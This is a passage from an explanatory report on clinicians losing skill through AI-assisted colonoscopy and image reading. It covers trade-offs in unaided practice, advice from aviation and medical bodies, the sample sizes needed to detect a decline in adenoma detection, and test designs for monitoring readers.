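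Δ, the detection given up by practising without AI, depends on who is practising. The five points match the gain from AI in the American veterans' hospitals. A meta-analysis of 28 trials, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 20% in relative terms, which would be between five and six points for a doctor who starts at 28%. In Norway, AI raised the share of patients in whom less experienced doctors detected polyps by 7.6 percentage points, but experienced doctors gained nothing measurable. AAMC describes a Danish study in which only the experienced doctors clearly improved. A clinic would do better to measure its own Δ than to use a published figure.

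A clinic might also choose which patients its doctors examine without AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found that AI did not significantly raise the adenoma detection rate overall, but an exploratory analysis showed a gain of 7.9 percentage points among patients with a positive stool test. Keeping the AI on for those patients would mean fewer adenomas missed because of unaided practice, though doctors would then practise mostly on patients with fewer adenomas to find.

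The benefit of practice, δ, is much less certain. Six points is the drop that Budzyń and colleagues reported in Poland, and using it here assumes that AI caused the drop and that practice would have prevented it. But the Polish doctors were still doing 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI when their unaided detection fell. If doing almost half of these cases unaided didn't protect them, doing 10% seems unlikely to. And if a change in patients caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill that practice could have preserved.

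With 10% of cases done unaided, the share of later cases without sound machine help would have to exceed these figures:

| Detection lost on practice cases (Δ) | Practice preserves 1 point (δ = 0.01) | Practice preserves 3 points (δ = 0.03) | Practice preserves 6 points (δ = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 points | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 8 points | 80% | 27% | 13% |

Practice on stored images can come close to the top row. A radiologist can read a mammogram unaided, record an answer and then see the machine's reading before sending the report. The report can still include a cancer that only the machine found, so Δ is close to zero and practice mainly takes time. Δ won't be exactly zero if readers refuse to revise their answers, as the veterinary radiologists usually did, so a hospital might prefer to send disagreements to a colleague.

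Endoscopists don't get this second chance. Software could go through the recording afterwards, but removing a polyp found that way would take another procedure.

The formula leaves out false alarms and gives a tiny polyp the same weight as a cancer. It also treats δ as fixed, although the benefit must depend on how much people practise. The first few unaided cases each month probably preserve more skill than later ones, since Tatel found that even infrequent chances to perform a task slowed skill loss. This is a reason to choose a small q. But researchers have not compared different amounts of unaided practice in image readers, so 10% is only an example.

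### What regulators, medical societies and hospitals recommend

Aviation has the most detailed advice, but it doesn't set an amount either. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and perhaps whole flights. Captains should decide case by case, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The agency advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

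The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious about hand-flying with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the agency asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and reports that airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

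Both documents are advisory. The FAA drew on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that weak manual flying is dangerous but not how much practice prevents it. EASA wants airlines to check their flight data for changes in how precisely pilots fly. Comparing those data across airlines with such different policies could be informative, though the airlines also differ in their routes, aircraft and pilots. For now, the best evidence on outcomes is observational, such as Ebbatson's finding that pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand held a steadier airspeed.

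Marchi and Corbetta (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* that the FAA mandates minimum hours of manual flying, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's advice against quotas. In their survey of 118 specialists who perform lung procedures, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of unaided procedures. The specialty has barely started using AI, so these opinions show that such rules might be acceptable, but not that they would work.

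In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* online (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). It recommends that clinics monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI. A clinic might also need a "washout" period without AI to see how AI has affected its doctors, and could withdraw the AI if it does harm. Of the experts who voted, 92% agreed with the monitoring recommendation, but there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so the advice rests on expert opinion. The curriculum doesn't specify an amount of unaided practice or recommend when trainees should start using AI.

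The Dutch researchers who proposed "skill reallocation" to explain the Polish result go a little further. They want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to separately audit performance with and without AI.

The advice in medical imaging is less specific. Elnaeem describes calls in the literature of the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology for training that preserves unaided competence, and recommends that departments audit their own use of AI. Neither specifies how many scans to do unaided.

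Hospitals have also begun introducing their own safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, October 2026). Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). There seem to be no published data yet on whether such measures prevent skills from declining.

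### How many procedures a test needs

A clinic that follows the European advice and monitors its ADR has to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose that it compares unaided detection in two periods. The number of procedures it needs in each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two periods. The figure 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that a real fall of the stated size would produce a significant result four times out of five.

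For a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them unaided, the formula gives:

| Fall in detection rate | Procedures needed in each period | Years for one doctor to perform them |
|---|---|---|
| 28% to 18% | About 270 | 5 |
| 28% to 22% | About 810 | 16 |
| 28% to 25% | About 3,400 | 68 |
| 28% to 26% | About 7,700 | 155 |

One doctor's adenoma detection rate over a few months is almost useless for detecting a decline of the size reported in Poland. Over 50 procedures, a doctor with a true rate of 28% can easily record anything between 16% and 40% by chance alone. The same doctor's rate can also vary by more than 10% because of time pressure, tiredness and differences between patients, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*.

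One experienced Norwegian doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 procedures in each phase. A change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and this was the largest drop among six doctors, so a clinic could easily mistake chance variation for a loss of skill. If a manager sent this doctor for retraining, the rate might well recover even if the retraining had no effect.

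Research teams can also underestimate the sample size they need. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370. The experienced doctors performed about 1,050 to 1,090 per phase, more than planned, which would have given roughly a 70% chance of detecting a change that large.

A clinic can reach 810 unaided procedures sooner by pooling its doctors' results. Twenty doctors who each do 50 a year would get there in about ten months. The pooled rate can show whether the clinic has a problem, but not which doctor is declining, and it could hide a few doctors getting worse while others improve.

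A clinic can also save time by collecting a large baseline before it introduces AI, when every procedure is unaided. It can't collect that baseline once every room has AI. A larger baseline reduces the number of later procedures needed to detect a fall from 28% to 22%, down to about 375 if the baseline is very large.

### Unaided sessions chosen at random

If doctors choose when to work without AI, they may keep it on for difficult patients or switch it off on quiet days. A computer should therefore pick the unaided sessions at random. Comparing them with AI sessions from the same months gives the clinic its own value of Δ.

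To detect a decline, the clinic has to compare unaided sessions over time, but a run of healthier patients could lower the detection rate even if the doctors' skill hasn't changed. Healthier patients should also lower detection in the AI sessions, so if only unaided detection falls, a change in patients is probably not the cause. Comparing both kinds of session needs about twice as many procedures in each group, and it can miss a decline that affects both, such as one caused by careless steering of the camera.

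A stronger design would compare doctors who use AI with doctors who have not yet started. A hospital group could introduce the AI at randomly chosen clinics first, as the American veterans' hospitals did, and hold unaided sessions at every clinic. Stopping the AI for several weeks at some clinics would help show whether any decline is a temporary habit or a lasting loss of skill.

### Standard test sets

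For stored images, a hospital can test for decline faster by giving readers a set of cases with known diagnoses. Everyone reads the same images, so differences between patients don't matter, and the set can contain far more targets than ordinary work does.

Detecting a fall in a reader's sensitivity from 80% to 70% would take about 290 targets per test if each test used different cases. If the same cases are reused and the reader's answer changes on 20% of the targets, about 155 are enough. That is still a lot for one reader, who also has to read the normal images. Readers may also remember reused cases. Swapping in new cases of similar difficulty reduces this problem but increases the number of targets needed.

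People also behave differently when they know they're being tested. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory test than in the clinic. A test set mainly measures what readers can do when they try, so it could fail to detect the loss of effort that may explain the Polish result. Mixing test cases into ordinary work, as airports do with fictitious weapons, comes closer to measuring everyday performance.

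The FAA notes that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand in tests are familiar and repetitive, so a good performance may not reflect their underlying skill. The agency recommends adding unexpected situations, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. An equivalent for radiologists would be a complete case with earlier scans to compare, an unusual abnormality and no on-screen prompts.

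Wachter suggests building such checks into the tools, so that an AI system periodically tests or coaches its user. This would be easy with stored images, because the software could withhold its marks on a random case and record what the reader finds.

### Recording false alarms as well as finds

Any of these tests should record false alarms, so that the hospital can use d′ to distinguish a loss of ability from a stricter standard for reporting a target. This is easy with a test set because the hospital knows which cases are normal. Incident reports can't replace these tests because a target that everyone missed never gets reported. AHRQ suggests adding categories for AI errors to incident reports, which would help hospitals learn from the errors that someone noticed.

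Colonoscopy has no true false-alarm rate, but clinics can record how often doctors remove tissue that turns out to be harmless and how long they spend inspecting the bowel. During unaided sessions, clinics could also leave the software running with its boxes hidden. If doctors began to miss more of the polyps that the software detected, they would probably be getting worse at noticing or recognising polyps. If the software detected fewer polyps, the doctors might be exposing less of the bowel, or the patients might be healthier. Clinics would have to decide beforehand what to do if only the software detected a dangerous-looking growth.
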